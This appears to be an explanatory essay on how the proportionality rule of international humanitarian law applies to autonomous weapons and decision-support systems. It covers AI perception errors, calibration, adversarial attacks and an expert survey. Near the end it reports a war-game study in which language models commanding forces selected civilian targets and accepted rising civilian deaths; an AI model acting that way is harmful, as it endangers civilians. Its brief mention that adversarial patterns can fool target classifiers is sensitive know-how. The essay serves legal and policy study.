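# Proportionality judgements in military systems whose AI perception can be attacked, drift or fail in new environments

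## The proportionality rule and how a machine perceives a target

Under the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, an attack on a military target can sometimes be lawful even if it kills civilians nearby. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Commanders have long made this judgement from maps, aerial photographs and scouts' reports. Armed forces are now adding software that picks out vehicles and people in sensor images, and some weapons can strike what their sensors find without anyone approving the strike.

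For example, a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until a target appears, might be flying above a road at the edge of a town. An army truck loaded with artillery shells has stopped there, about forty metres from a market where people are buying food, and it will probably drive on within the hour. The munition's camera feeds a trained perception model, which turns sensor data into labels, counts and locations of people and objects. Its output is one military truck and six people. A strike would destroy the truck and its shells, but it might also kill shoppers, of whom there may be far more than six.

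### The treaty rule and its terms

The main written source of the rule is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, but the United States had signed it without ratifying it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, also counts the rule as customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. The ICRC gives its reading of the rule in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025.

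The rule appears twice in the Protocol. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack which "may be expected to cause" incidental civilian death, injury, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to refrain from launching any such attack.

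"Expected" harm is whatever harm the attacker can reasonably foresee. The ICRC reads this broadly, to include harm to the people at the stalls, damage to the stalls themselves, and indirect effects that occur later or further away, as long as the attack causes them. For example, the shells in the truck may detonate and widen the blast, or, if a water main runs under the road, a hospital may lose its supply. "Incidental" harm is a by-product of an attack on something else. An attacker who aims at the shoppers breaks a different rule, which applies regardless of the military gain.

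The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which the ICRC takes to mean substantial and relatively close, not speculative. Depriving a gun battery of this afternoon's shells would count, but the hope of discouraging other drivers would not. States disagree about how broadly the attacker may assess the advantage. Ten of them, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that it should be the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, but only if the whole is a finite event with defined limits. In its example, loitering munitions are sent against radars during a larger air attack on an air-defence system, and the advantage of the larger attack may be considered in judging each strike. By the same logic, destroying the truck counts for more if it is one step in a planned assault on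 the battery. If the munition happened upon the truck, only the truck's own value counts.

"Excessive" is the hardest word, since the treaty attaches no figure or ratio to it. At a course for US Army judge advocates in April 2007, Wright asked a senior legal planner from the Israeli military, an ICRC legal adviser and a prominent American commentator on humanitarian law whether there was any consensus on its meaning. Their answers ranged widely, from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable. *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* argues that lives call for a more stringent appraisal than property does. That sounds right, but it gives no threshold. A commander who knew exactly how many civilians would die could therefore still face a hard judgement, and lawyers dispute whether any machine could make it.

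### A judgement made in advance

Commanders must judge proportionality before an attack, using information from all sources reasonably available at the time, so comparing the resulting harm and advantage afterwards cannot settle whether the attack was lawful. Commanders gain no legal advantage by avoiding information because, in the ICRC's account, they must do everything feasible to obtain what they need for a meaningful assessment. They must also keep that information up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

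The usual test for a proportionality judgement comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. The tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), gives the test as whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, who made "reasonable use" of the information at hand, could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties.

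The judges noted that the rule refers to what the attacker expected and anticipated, not to the damage or advantage that followed. They also cited a declaration by Germany that commanders should not be judged in hindsight. Applying this test, they found a shelling disproportionate even though half of its victims were soldiers, because its planners could clearly expect excessive civilian loss when they conceived it. So a strike on the truck may have been unlawful even if, by luck, it hurt nobody. A strike that killed a busload of people may have been lawful if no reasonable observer could have foreseen their presence.

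For a commander who relies on a perception model, the important words are "reasonable use". The information available includes the count of six people and anything the commander knows about how often such counts are wrong. A reasonable person would not use the count and ignore that knowledge.

The Galić test has a weaker legal basis than its fame suggests, because Galić was charged with terror and attacks on civilians, not with disproportionate attacks as such. The judges treated apparent disproportion as possible evidence that civilians were the real target. The article *Proportionality in Customary International Law* criticises the proportionality standard as badly unclear and partly blames international tribunals for having produced no direct case law on it.

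Criminal liability for an individual requires more than a breach of the Protocol. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes disproportionate attack a war crime in Article 8(2)(b)(iv). Dahl (2017), a former Judge Advocate General of Norway, explains in *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(iv)* that the accused must have launched the attack intentionally and in the knowledge that it would cause incidental harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The drafters added the words "clearly" and "overall", which do not appear in the Protocol, as *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* records, and the phrase "concrete and direct overall" advantage can look like a contradiction in terms. The Protocol also covers harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, whereas the crime requires knowledge that the attack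 will cause it. A commander who trusts a poor count and fires on the truck could therefore put the state in breach of the Protocol while falling well short of what a conviction requires.

### Three neighbouring rules

Proportionality applies alongside three other rules, and people often call all four "proportionality". An attack on the truck by the market can break any one of them without breaking the others.

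Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if its destruction, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. An army truck full of shells meets both conditions. An identical truck that a trader has bought to carry onions meets neither, so attacking it is unlawful even if nobody would be hurt. The ICRC regards a civilian lorry that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front as a military objective only while the army uses it that way, so the lorry can change from a lawful target to a protected object without changing shape or colour.

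The ban on indiscriminate attacks, in Article 51(4), concerns how the attacker directs the force. It covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, weapons that cannot be so directed, and weapons whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. If the commander sets the munition to strike troop carriers on a road where civilian lorries could reasonably be expected to trigger it too, the attack is indiscriminate in the ICRC's view, even if the munition happens to hit the army truck. The same applies if the commander has no idea what else might trigger the munition, which the ICRC likens to blind firing. Disproportionate attacks differ in substance, because even a perfectly aimed strike on a perfectly identified truck can be disproportionate. The Protocol's drafting can obscure this difference, since Article 51(5)(b) lists disproportionate attacks as one example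 of indiscriminate ones.

Precautions are duties of conduct. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Above the market road, this might mean waiting ten minutes until the truck has passed the stalls, or using a smaller warhead. If another truck on an open stretch offers a similar advantage, the attacker must attack that one instead. A commander who could easily have waited but did not has broken the duty to take precautions, even if the deaths were few enough to count as proportionate. In the report of its expert meeting on proportionality, the ICRC treats precautions and proportionality as separate conditions, so incidental harm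 is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm.

Proportionality therefore concerns the harm that remains once the target is a genuine military objective, the weapon is properly directed and the attacker has taken all feasible steps to spare civilians. Distinction depends mainly on what the truck is, whereas proportionality depends on who and what surrounds it, what the warhead will do to them, and how much the truck matters to the battle. A camera can help establish some of these facts, but it will not show how much the shells matter to the opponent's battery.

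### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. As the ICRC describes it, a person switches the weapon on, and it then applies force when sensor readings match a generalised target profile, such as the shape, heat signature, speed or direction of a type of military vehicle. Such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence. This definition includes landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons, but excludes remotely piloted drones whose operators pick each target.

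No definition of an autonomous weapon system has international agreement, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, noted. States have been trying to agree on one in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Much of the argument has been over the verb "identify". A draft by the group's chair covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target without intervention by a human user, and whether to add "identify" became one of the most debated issues of the week, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has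 all three verbs, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* lists the return of "identify" among the chair's changes. On its face, adding "identify", which is the perception model's task, narrows the definition, since a weapon must then do all three things to fall under it.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said in the later talks that a system still fits the description if it determines for itself which objects to strike within a category or class of targets. That would include a munition told to look for one type of truck, though a commander might object that a human has chosen its target. The talks have not produced a treaty. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the convention's review conference in November 2026 agreed only to continue the work for another two years, so the general rules set out above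 still apply.

A decision-support system is software that recommends or assesses targets for a human who decides on the attack. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such systems. Both kinds of system can use the same camera and perception model, but they differ in when a person makes the legal judgement.

Suppose that at ten o'clock a commander activates the munition for two hours over five kilometres of road, with army trucks as the target profile. The truck stops by the market at twenty past eleven. Because the weapon is autonomous, the commander made the judgement at ten o'clock, and it had to cover every truck that might appear on that road until noon. The ICRC says users must ensure that all possible strikes will comply with the law throughout the area and period of operation, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes after activation. It argues that the attack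 legally begins at activation, though it acknowledges that views on this differ. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the decision to use force can come much earlier than with other weapons, and so rests on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike.

With a decision-support system, an officer looks at the screen at twenty past eleven, sees the truck, the box drawn around it and the number six, and decides. This judgement is later and more specific, but it may be no better informed. If the officer has no other view of the road, they will also miss whatever the model missed.

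The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons today are used only where there are no civilians, against missiles, radars or warships, and that a human supervises almost all of them in real time. It also sees the range of targets and settings widening, citing loitering munitions as an example, and wants a treaty to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians.

### How a perception model works

A modern perception model is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, whose values developers set by training. They gather aerial images of roads and towns, and people draw a box round each object of interest and label it as a military truck, civilian truck or person. The model produces its own boxes and labels for the same images, badly at first. A formula called the loss function expresses the mismatch as a single number, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter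 to reduce it. After many rounds, the model's output comes close to the human labels. The developers then run the model on images they held back from training and report its accuracy on those.

This procedure does not teach the model the legal concept of a military objective. The model learns whatever pixel patterns separated the labels in the training images. For an army truck, these may be the outline of the cab and the canvas cover, but they may also include the muddy track on which most of the army trucks in those images happened to be standing.

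For each frame of video, the software outputs a list of detections, each with a label, the position of a box and a score between 0 and 1, such as "military truck, 0.92" or "person, 0.71". Engineers set a threshold, and the software drops detections that score below it. A system of this kind counts people by counting the remaining person boxes, so it does not count shoppers under an awning or a family in the room behind the stalls.

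The score is the model's confidence. It looks like a probability, but training does not guarantee that it behaves like one. A model is calibrated if, among all outputs with score *p*, the proportion that are right is also *p*:

P(correct | score = *p*) = *p*

Testers check calibration by grouping outputs with similar scores. If 200 truck detections score about 0.9, a model calibrated at that level gets about 180 of them right. If only 140 are right, the true rate is 70% and the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error, a common summary figure, is the average gap between score and success rate across the groups, weighted by the number of outputs in each.

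Calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of images, so an officer who reads "0.92" over a town may be seeing a score that is far too high, even if testers found the model's scores reliable over desert highways. Calibrated scores can also be uninformative. If 30% of the trucks in a test are military and the model scores every truck at 0.3, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help the officer distinguish military trucks from civilian ones.

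A model can report something that is absent (a false positive), such as a military truck where there is only the onion trader's, or miss something that is present (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In an invented test with 100 military trucks and 900 civilian ones, a model with a threshold of 0.5 finds 95 of the military trucks and wrongly flags 45 civilian ones. It mistakes only one civilian truck in twenty, but 32% of its 140 alarms are false because civilian trucks are nine times as common as military ones. At a threshold of 0.9, it wrongly flags only 7 civilian trucks, which reduces false alarms to 9%, but it misses 30 military trucks.

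Protecting civilians calls for a high threshold for labelling a truck a military target, because a false positive puts a civilian vehicle under attack. It calls for a low threshold for detecting people near the truck, because each false negative leaves a civilian out of the expected harm. Reporting a single accuracy figure for the whole model hides this difference.

All such figures hold for the tested conditions, meaning the range of places, weather, sensors, targets and countermeasures in which someone has measured the system's performance. Performance can be uneven. A model may count people well on open roads in daylight but badly in a crowded street or at dusk. Performance can also drift, for example when an army repaints its trucks or when war forces families into vehicles and places where they never appeared in the training images. An opponent can also mount an adversarial attack, which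 means deliberately manipulating the model's inputs or training data to make it err. For example, a pattern on a tarpaulin could make the model classify a military truck as a bus.

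## Whether a machine can weigh civilian harm against military advantage

Suppose the munition circling above the market road had perfect perception. It would correctly detect one army truck loaded with shells and fourteen civilians within reach of the blast, including those under the awnings. The attack would still require a judgement about whether killing some of those civilians would be excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying the shells. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that no machine can make that judgement, and if they are right, better sensors would not help.

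Their argument has four steps. First, the rule calls for an evaluative comparison, a judgement of how much two things matter. Second, civilian harm and military advantage share no unit, so arithmetic cannot supply that comparison. Third, a machine can therefore only apply values that people fixed earlier. Fourth, the machine does not make the judgement the law demands. Someone can accept all four steps and still think that an autonomous weapon may lawfully strike the truck, because a person made the judgement beforehand. Much of the dispute is about whether that earlier judgement is enough.

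### The case against machine weighing

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential report, called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that proportionality takes more than balancing quantities, that programmers cannot foresee every situation, that a small change in the facts can reverse the lawful answer, and that software cannot reproduce the mental processes by which a commander reaches that answer. In its summary of the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) said such weapons would "inherently lack human qualities" that act as legal and non-legal checks on killing civilians.

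Compassion might serve as a non-legal check. A soldier legally entitled to fire on the truck may hold back on seeing children at the stalls. That is a reason to want a person involved, but it doesn't show that a machine would get the legal comparison wrong. A reply on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, claimed that the proposed ban would itself erode distinction and proportionality. That would be true if machines spared civilians whom soldiers would have killed, but in 2012 nobody had enough evidence to tell whether they would.

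Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, made the objection more precise by dividing proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to minimise harm once someone has decided to attack, by choosing a suitable weapon and directing it well. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all, given the harm to civilians and the military advantage that would result. Sharkey accepts that software can help with the easy problem, but he regards the hard one as a qualitative human decision for which no metric exists.

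At the market, the easy problem is choosing the size of the warhead, the angle of approach and the minute of the strike. The work is demanding, but it is "easy" in the sense that its goal can be measured. An engineer can work out which of two warheads would kill fewer shoppers without judging whether destroying the truck would justify any deaths.

### What armed forces already calculate

Armed forces have worked on the easy problem for decades. The US procedure, collateral damage estimation, appears in a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2012). It has five levels, and analysts move to a higher level only when they need to.

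At the first level they confirm what the target is and mark out a hazard area around it, using cautious assumptions about how far a weapon's effects might reach. If nothing civilian lies inside, they record a low estimate and stop. Otherwise they move up, and each level replaces a general assumption with a more specific one, which usually shrinks the hazard area. The second level takes account of the size of the target and the broad class of weapon. The third looks at particular warheads and fuses, and the fourth at refinements such as how neighbouring buildings would stand up to the blast. If civilians are still at risk after all that, the analysts go to the fifth level and estimate casualties. In simplified form:

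expected casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × share of them killed or seriously injured

In an invented example, a blast covers 300 square metres of a market with one shopper per 15 square metres, so it reaches 20 people. If 40% of them are killed or seriously injured, the estimated harm is 8 people. The density normally comes from assumptions about the type of place and the time of day. Perfect perception would replace it with a count. If the count were 14, the estimate at the same 40% would be 5.6, and a smaller warhead that reached only four of those people would lower it to 1.6.

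The method leaves out secondary explosions because analysts cannot predict them consistently, though these might do most of the damage if the target is a truck full of artillery shells. It also leaves out civilians who wander into the area without the analysts' knowledge. Perfect perception at the moment of firing would reveal those civilians, but analysts still could not predict secondary explosions consistently.

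Commanders then compare the estimate with a limit set for the operation, which US forces have called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, this limit was 30. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more civilians than that. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

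The casualty threshold therefore determined who made the decision. A strike with an estimate of 31 deaths could still be lawful, but the file had to go to Washington. An estimate of 29 did not guarantee that a strike was lawful, since even one expected death can be excessive if the target has almost no military value. The casualty estimate does not take the target's value into account, so the commander must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive. Software already does part of the estimation, and a machine could take over all five levels, but this would not address Sharkey's hard problem of weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

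### Comparing things that share no unit

One can write the hard problem as an inequality. An attack is disproportionate if

*H* > *c* × *A*

where *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* is the military advantage anticipated, and *c* is the amount of civilian harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Any computer can check the inequality once it has the three numbers. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes the difficulty in these terms in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an article on an experiment he helped to run. Of the coefficient, he remarks: "Nobody can actually say what this number should be." The advantage has no agreed scale either. An army can count the shells on the truck, but it has no unit for what their loss would do to the enemy's afternoon.

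The lack of a common unit is a real obstacle, but it is not enough to prove the critics' case. People often compare things without one. Courts put a sum on a lost leg, and doctors weigh months of life against pain. Some comparisons in war are also obvious. Killing forty shoppers to destroy a field kitchen would be excessive on any view, and cracking a shop window to destroy an army's headquarters would not. Without a common unit, neither commanders nor computers can set a precise exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. This counts against machines in particular only if humans have some faculty for making such comparisons that machines lack, as Human Rights Watch claims.

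Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli legal scholar, suggests measuring military advantage in the same unit as civilian harm by restating it, wherever possible, as lives saved. He was responding to Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), the research report on the experiment. If the shells would otherwise have killed ten soldiers, the commander can more easily compare the soldiers' lives with the civilians' lives.

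That would help a machine as well as a commander, but it still requires a coefficient. Someone must decide how many enemy civilians may die to save one of the attacker's own soldiers, and armies, lawyers and philosophers disagree about that. Someone must also forecast the ten deaths. Kremnitzer admits that estimating the lives saved is hard, and he offers a second check without arithmetic, in which commanders ask what toll among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. A programmer could store their answers, but the exercise itself depends on having civilians of one's own to imagine losing.

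### Thresholds set in advance

Some engineers and lawyers accept that a machine can only apply values people gave it, but think this is enough. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed such a system in the late 2000s and called it an ethical governor. It is software that sits between a weapon's targeting system and its trigger and can block the shot. It takes the target's military importance as one of its inputs and searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination that achieves the required effect with the least civilian harm. It permits fire only if that harm stays within what the target's importance allows.

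Suppose, again with invented figures, that the large warhead would almost certainly destroy the truck and would kill six shoppers. The small one would probably destroy it and would kill two, or one if it came in from the side away from the stalls. If the programmed limit for an ammunition truck is one civilian death, the software selects the small warhead and the approach away from the stalls. If the limit is zero, it holds fire. The search automates the solution to Sharkey's easy problem. His hard problem is reduced to one table entry, the limit for ammunition trucks, which a human set.

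Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of armed conflict, defended this arrangement with Jeffrey Thurnher in "Out of the Loop" (2013). They doubted that machines would soon be able to make robust assessments of military advantage. In their view the law did not require machines to do so, because commanders could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target before launch, keep it conservative, and adjust it as the campaign developed. On this account the commander, not the weapon, judges proportionality in advance for a class of cases, and the software keeps the strike within the limits of that judgement.

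A low limit on civilian deaths avoids the need for a precise judgement about each target. If one death is acceptable for any ammunition truck in this campaign, nobody needs to know whether the right figure for a particular truck is three or five. However, the attacker gives up some strikes that the law would have allowed.

The weak point is the estimate of military advantage. A limit of one civilian death is conservative only while destroying an ammunition truck brings enough advantage to justify that death, and the advantage can collapse in an hour. Suppose that at eleven o'clock the attacker's aircraft destroy the gun battery waiting for the truck's shells. At twenty past eleven the truck looks no different. The perfect camera reports everything in view correctly, the software finds an option that would kill one shopper, and the weapon fires for a much smaller advantage than the commander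 expected.

*Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), by Marco Sassòli, a professor of international humanitarian law in Geneva, identifies a central difficulty. The military advantage of hitting a given object changes constantly with the course of operations and the attacker's plans, so a machine would need continuous updates on both. Sassòli thought that lawyers and armed forces could work out more objective indicators for proportionality, which commanders need anyway, and that engineers might then program them. But the updates would be hard to supply, because the weapon would have to keep its communications link in the middle of a battle and headquarters staff would have to keep revising the value of targets such as trucks.

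A newer objection to the critics' third step is that it describes an older kind of software. Arkin's governor has explicit limits that a person can read and change, but a model trained on thousands of past decisions does not. It could judge a case that no programmer had considered, such as a truck beside a school bus, so it applies "values fixed earlier" only in the loose sense that an officer trained at staff college does. This objection weakens the third step but does little to support Schmitt and Thurnher's defence, which relies on a commander who knows the limit and has chosen it. A commander who activates a weapon that learned to judge proportionality from past decisions does not know exactly what judgement they have adopted.

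### Whether the law requires a person to decide

The ICRC objects regardless of what software can do. It holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, must remain accountable for that determination, and cannot delegate it to machine processes. Its case is partly textual, in that states and armed groups are abstractions that can obey the law only through people, and Article 57 places some of its duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. It also points out that the Geneva expert group has affirmed that human judgement is essential for autonomous weapons to comply with the law.

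This account of who bears the duty is hard to fault, and Schmitt and Thurnher have no reason to reject it. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out certain technical tasks, provided that a human assesses whether their output is sufficient for a lawful attack. But requiring a human to decide does not settle when the decision must be made. If a commander decides at ten o'clock to allow at most one civilian death and then activates the weapon, a human has made the determination, even if the weapon strikes later.

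The ICRC and the defenders of thresholds disagree mainly about whether such a determination remains valid over time. According to the ICRC, instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be disproportionate continues after launch. A technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not by itself discharge the attacker's duties either. A programmed casualty limit is an instruction issued in advance, so on this reading it can support the commander's judgement but cannot replace it, and the commander should supervise the attack where feasible.

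Some states lean the other way. In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons to the Geneva talks. The articles would have an attacker assess proportionality by considering, among other things, whether civilians will be present in the area while the weapon operates and how well the weapon performs in targeting. A commander can make this kind of judgement, about a place and a period of time, beforehand.

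How much these positions differ depends heavily on the setting. Over open sea, with a target that is always worth hitting and nobody else for miles, a judgement made at ten o'clock will still be sound at noon. On the market road it may be wrong by eleven, and even perfect perception of the road would not prevent this, because the fact that changed was elsewhere.

### How far experts agree

All these arguments use the human commander as the standard. Statman, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, ran an experiment with Sulitzeanu-Kenan, the statistician Micha Mandel and others to test how good that standard is. A value judgement has no measurable right answer, so they looked for signs of reliability. They checked whether experts agree with one another, whether their answers respond to things that should matter, such as the importance of the target, and whether those answers stay the same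 when something irrelevant changes.

The 1,483 participants included 289 academics from 11 countries, all of whom had published on the law or ethics of war. Another 234 were military officers from the United States and Israel, whose armies have both seen a good deal of recent fighting. The remaining 960 were a sample of the American public.

Every participant read two scenarios from the same imaginary war, in which one country has invaded another without justification and the defender has a chance to strike back. In one scenario the target is the invader's general headquarters, and losing it would considerably damage the invader's war effort. In the other it is a fairly small air base, and the invader has two more. Both targets are beside densely populated areas, and both opportunities will probably be gone by the next day. The researchers stipulated that there was no less harmful way to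 gain the advantage, so participants had to judge only proportionality, not precautions.

Participants who considered the target legitimate then chose one of four answers: the attack is permissible only if it endangers no civilians, it is permissible at almost any number of civilian deaths, it is permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to name, or they could not give a reasoned answer. To test for bias, the researchers varied the order of the scenarios, described the attack to some people as past and to others as future, and told some that it would kill about 30 civilians.

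The experts did well at the abstract level. Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, while members of the public divided fairly evenly among the three substantive ones. The experts also tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the proportionality rule implies they should, but the public did not do so reliably. Irrelevant features had some influence on the academics' answers but no detectable influence on the officers'.

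The numbers themselves were another matter. The table gives the highest civilian death toll that participants would permit, for those who named a figure.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

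Among the academics, who write about the subject for a living, a quarter would have stopped the attack on the headquarters at 50 deaths or fewer, and another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. A few participants named enormous figures, which distorted the means. The officers' mean for the headquarters was 11,448, against a median of 50.

Statman and colleagues looked for subgroups that might agree better. Nationality made a difference, but academic discipline and combat experience made no real difference. American academics and officers named higher figures than the others and disagreed more among themselves. As a practical test of agreement, the researchers checked whether the spread of the middle half of a group's answers was no larger than the median. No group passed. Non-American academics judging the headquarters came closest, with a spread of 1.15 times the median, while American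 officers judging the same target had a spread of 5.43 times the median.

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues concluded in *Unreliable Protection* (2020), the journal article on the experiment, that the results cast doubt on the protection civilians receive even from armies that try to follow the rule. An earlier study, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), gives similar grounds for doubt. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Sharon Alon questioned 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. The respondents' judgements responded to the relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences.

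Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers in the experiment named a figure for the headquarters, so the table describes a minority of each group. The scenarios also gave little detail. Kremnitzer attributes part of the disagreement to different guesses about how much each attack would achieve, and a real commander would know more about that than a participant with a page of text. Participants also had to name a maximum, whereas a commander normally approves or rejects one strike with one estimate attached. Better information would probably narrow the spread, but it is unlikely to eliminate a tenfold range, since Kremnitzer's other two causes, the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions, would remain.

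### What the disagreement means for machines

The results show that competent commanders do not all reach the same answer, which weakens one common argument against machine weighing, that software could not find the answer a competent commander would. A machine that set the limit for the headquarters at 100 deaths would be well within the range of the experts' answers, and it could give the same answer each time it assessed the same case.

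But consistency is easy to achieve, since a machine that always gave the answer 5,000 would be consistent. Disagreement among people also doesn't justify handing the question to a machine. When judges differ over sentences, the usual remedies are guidelines, published reasons and appeals, and under all of these a person still has to justify the result. Two of the responses to the experiment take a similar approach. Amichai Cohen, an Israeli scholar of international law, argues in the 2019 report that proportionality was never meant to yield a number. In his view, it protects civilians by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, give warnings, leave the weighing to whoever knows most about the effects on civilians, and investigate afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the philosophical side of the experiment, draws on virtue ethics, which judges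 conduct by the character it expresses.

Software can do much of what Cohen lists, and may do some of it better than a tired staff officer. But an autonomous weapon that applies a stored limit is hard to reconcile with his demand that the best-informed person do the weighing. If the judgement depends on the attacker's character, the weapon can't make it, and Human Rights Watch's remark about missing human qualities becomes a legal argument as well as a moral one. Few lawyers would read the treaty that way, because the Galić test depends on what a reasonable person would have expected, not on whether the attacker was a good person.

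The figures offer some support for Schmitt and Thurnher's thresholds, because people who disagree about the maximum number of civilian deaths can still agree that a much lower number is acceptable. A cap of 15 deaths for the air base would fall within the limits given by roughly three-quarters of the academics who named a figure and a somewhat larger share of the officers. The cap would not satisfy those who answered that no civilian may die, whom the table leaves out, and it would forbid attacks that most of the experts thought lawful. It would also require a target whose military value stays steady, which is more plausible for an air base than for a truck.

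Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman add that experts do agree on extreme cases, where the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the gain, but that most real strikes fall in between. They also suggest that the drafters may have meant "excessive" to cover only the cases where the harm is enormous by comparison. If so, much of the problem becomes easier for both people and software.

Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, will produce a reasoned paragraph on proportionality for any scenario without anyone programming a limit first. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in command of forces in 90 simulated crises and recorded the targets they chose and the civilian deaths they accepted. All three selected some civilian objects as targets. The number of deaths they accepted rose as the crises went on and differed markedly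 between models.

Newer models have replaced all three, so the levels may be out of date. The study also measured conduct in a war game, so its results reflect distinction and whatever the simulation rewards, as well as proportionality. The variation between models is more informative because it resembles the variation Statman and colleagues found among people. An army that bought a different model would get a different coefficient, probably without knowing the size of either.

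Testers cannot score a model's answers on the middle cases as right or wrong, because the experts provide no correct answers for comparison. They could instead run the checks that Statman and colleagues applied to people. They would raise the value of the target while holding the deaths constant, to see whether the model permits a higher toll. They would then reverse the order of the scenarios or mention an irrelevant number, to see whether the permitted toll stays the same. A model that failed these checks would be unfit to advise on proportionality. Passing them would mean the model had matched the officers in the experiment, but the middle half of those officers' limits for the headquarters still ranged from 30 to 200 deaths.

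## How perception errors change the expected harm and the expected advantage

The model detected six people in footage from the camera above the market road, but fourteen were within reach of the blast. An officer who knows how often the model misses people can roughly correct for this. Six detections suggest seven or eight people if the model detects 80% of the people in scenes like this one, and fifteen if it detects only 40%. Without knowing the detection rate, the officer cannot tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

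The same difficulty arises when the model detects nobody, or classifies the onion trader's truck as an army truck. How far a commander can trust such an output depends on the model's error rates and on the base rate, which is how common civilians or military vehicles are in that place. The figures in the examples below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

### When the display reads "clear"

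Suppose a weapon checks the area around each suspected target for people before it strikes. Civilians are present in 10% of these scenes, with an average of five in each, and a strike would kill or seriously injure all of them. The display reads "clear" if the model detects nobody. The model misses all the civilians in 8% of the scenes that contain them, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, perhaps by labelling a row of sacks as people.

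It is tempting to read the 8% as the chance that a "clear" scene contains civilians. But the miss rate is the chance of a "clear" report when civilians are there, and the commander needs the reverse, the chance that civilians are there when the report is "clear". Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, converts one into the other (the bar means "given"):

P(civilians | "clear") = P("clear" | civilians) × P(civilians) ÷ P("clear")

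Counting scenes gives the same result. Of 10,000 scenes, 1,000 contain civilians, and the model labels 80 of those "clear". It also labels 8,550 of the 9,000 empty scenes "clear". So 80 of its 8,630 "clear" labels are wrong, or 0.9%. If each of those 80 scenes contains five civilians, expected casualties are about 0.05 per strike, or five per hundred strikes. "Expected" here means averaged over many similar cases.

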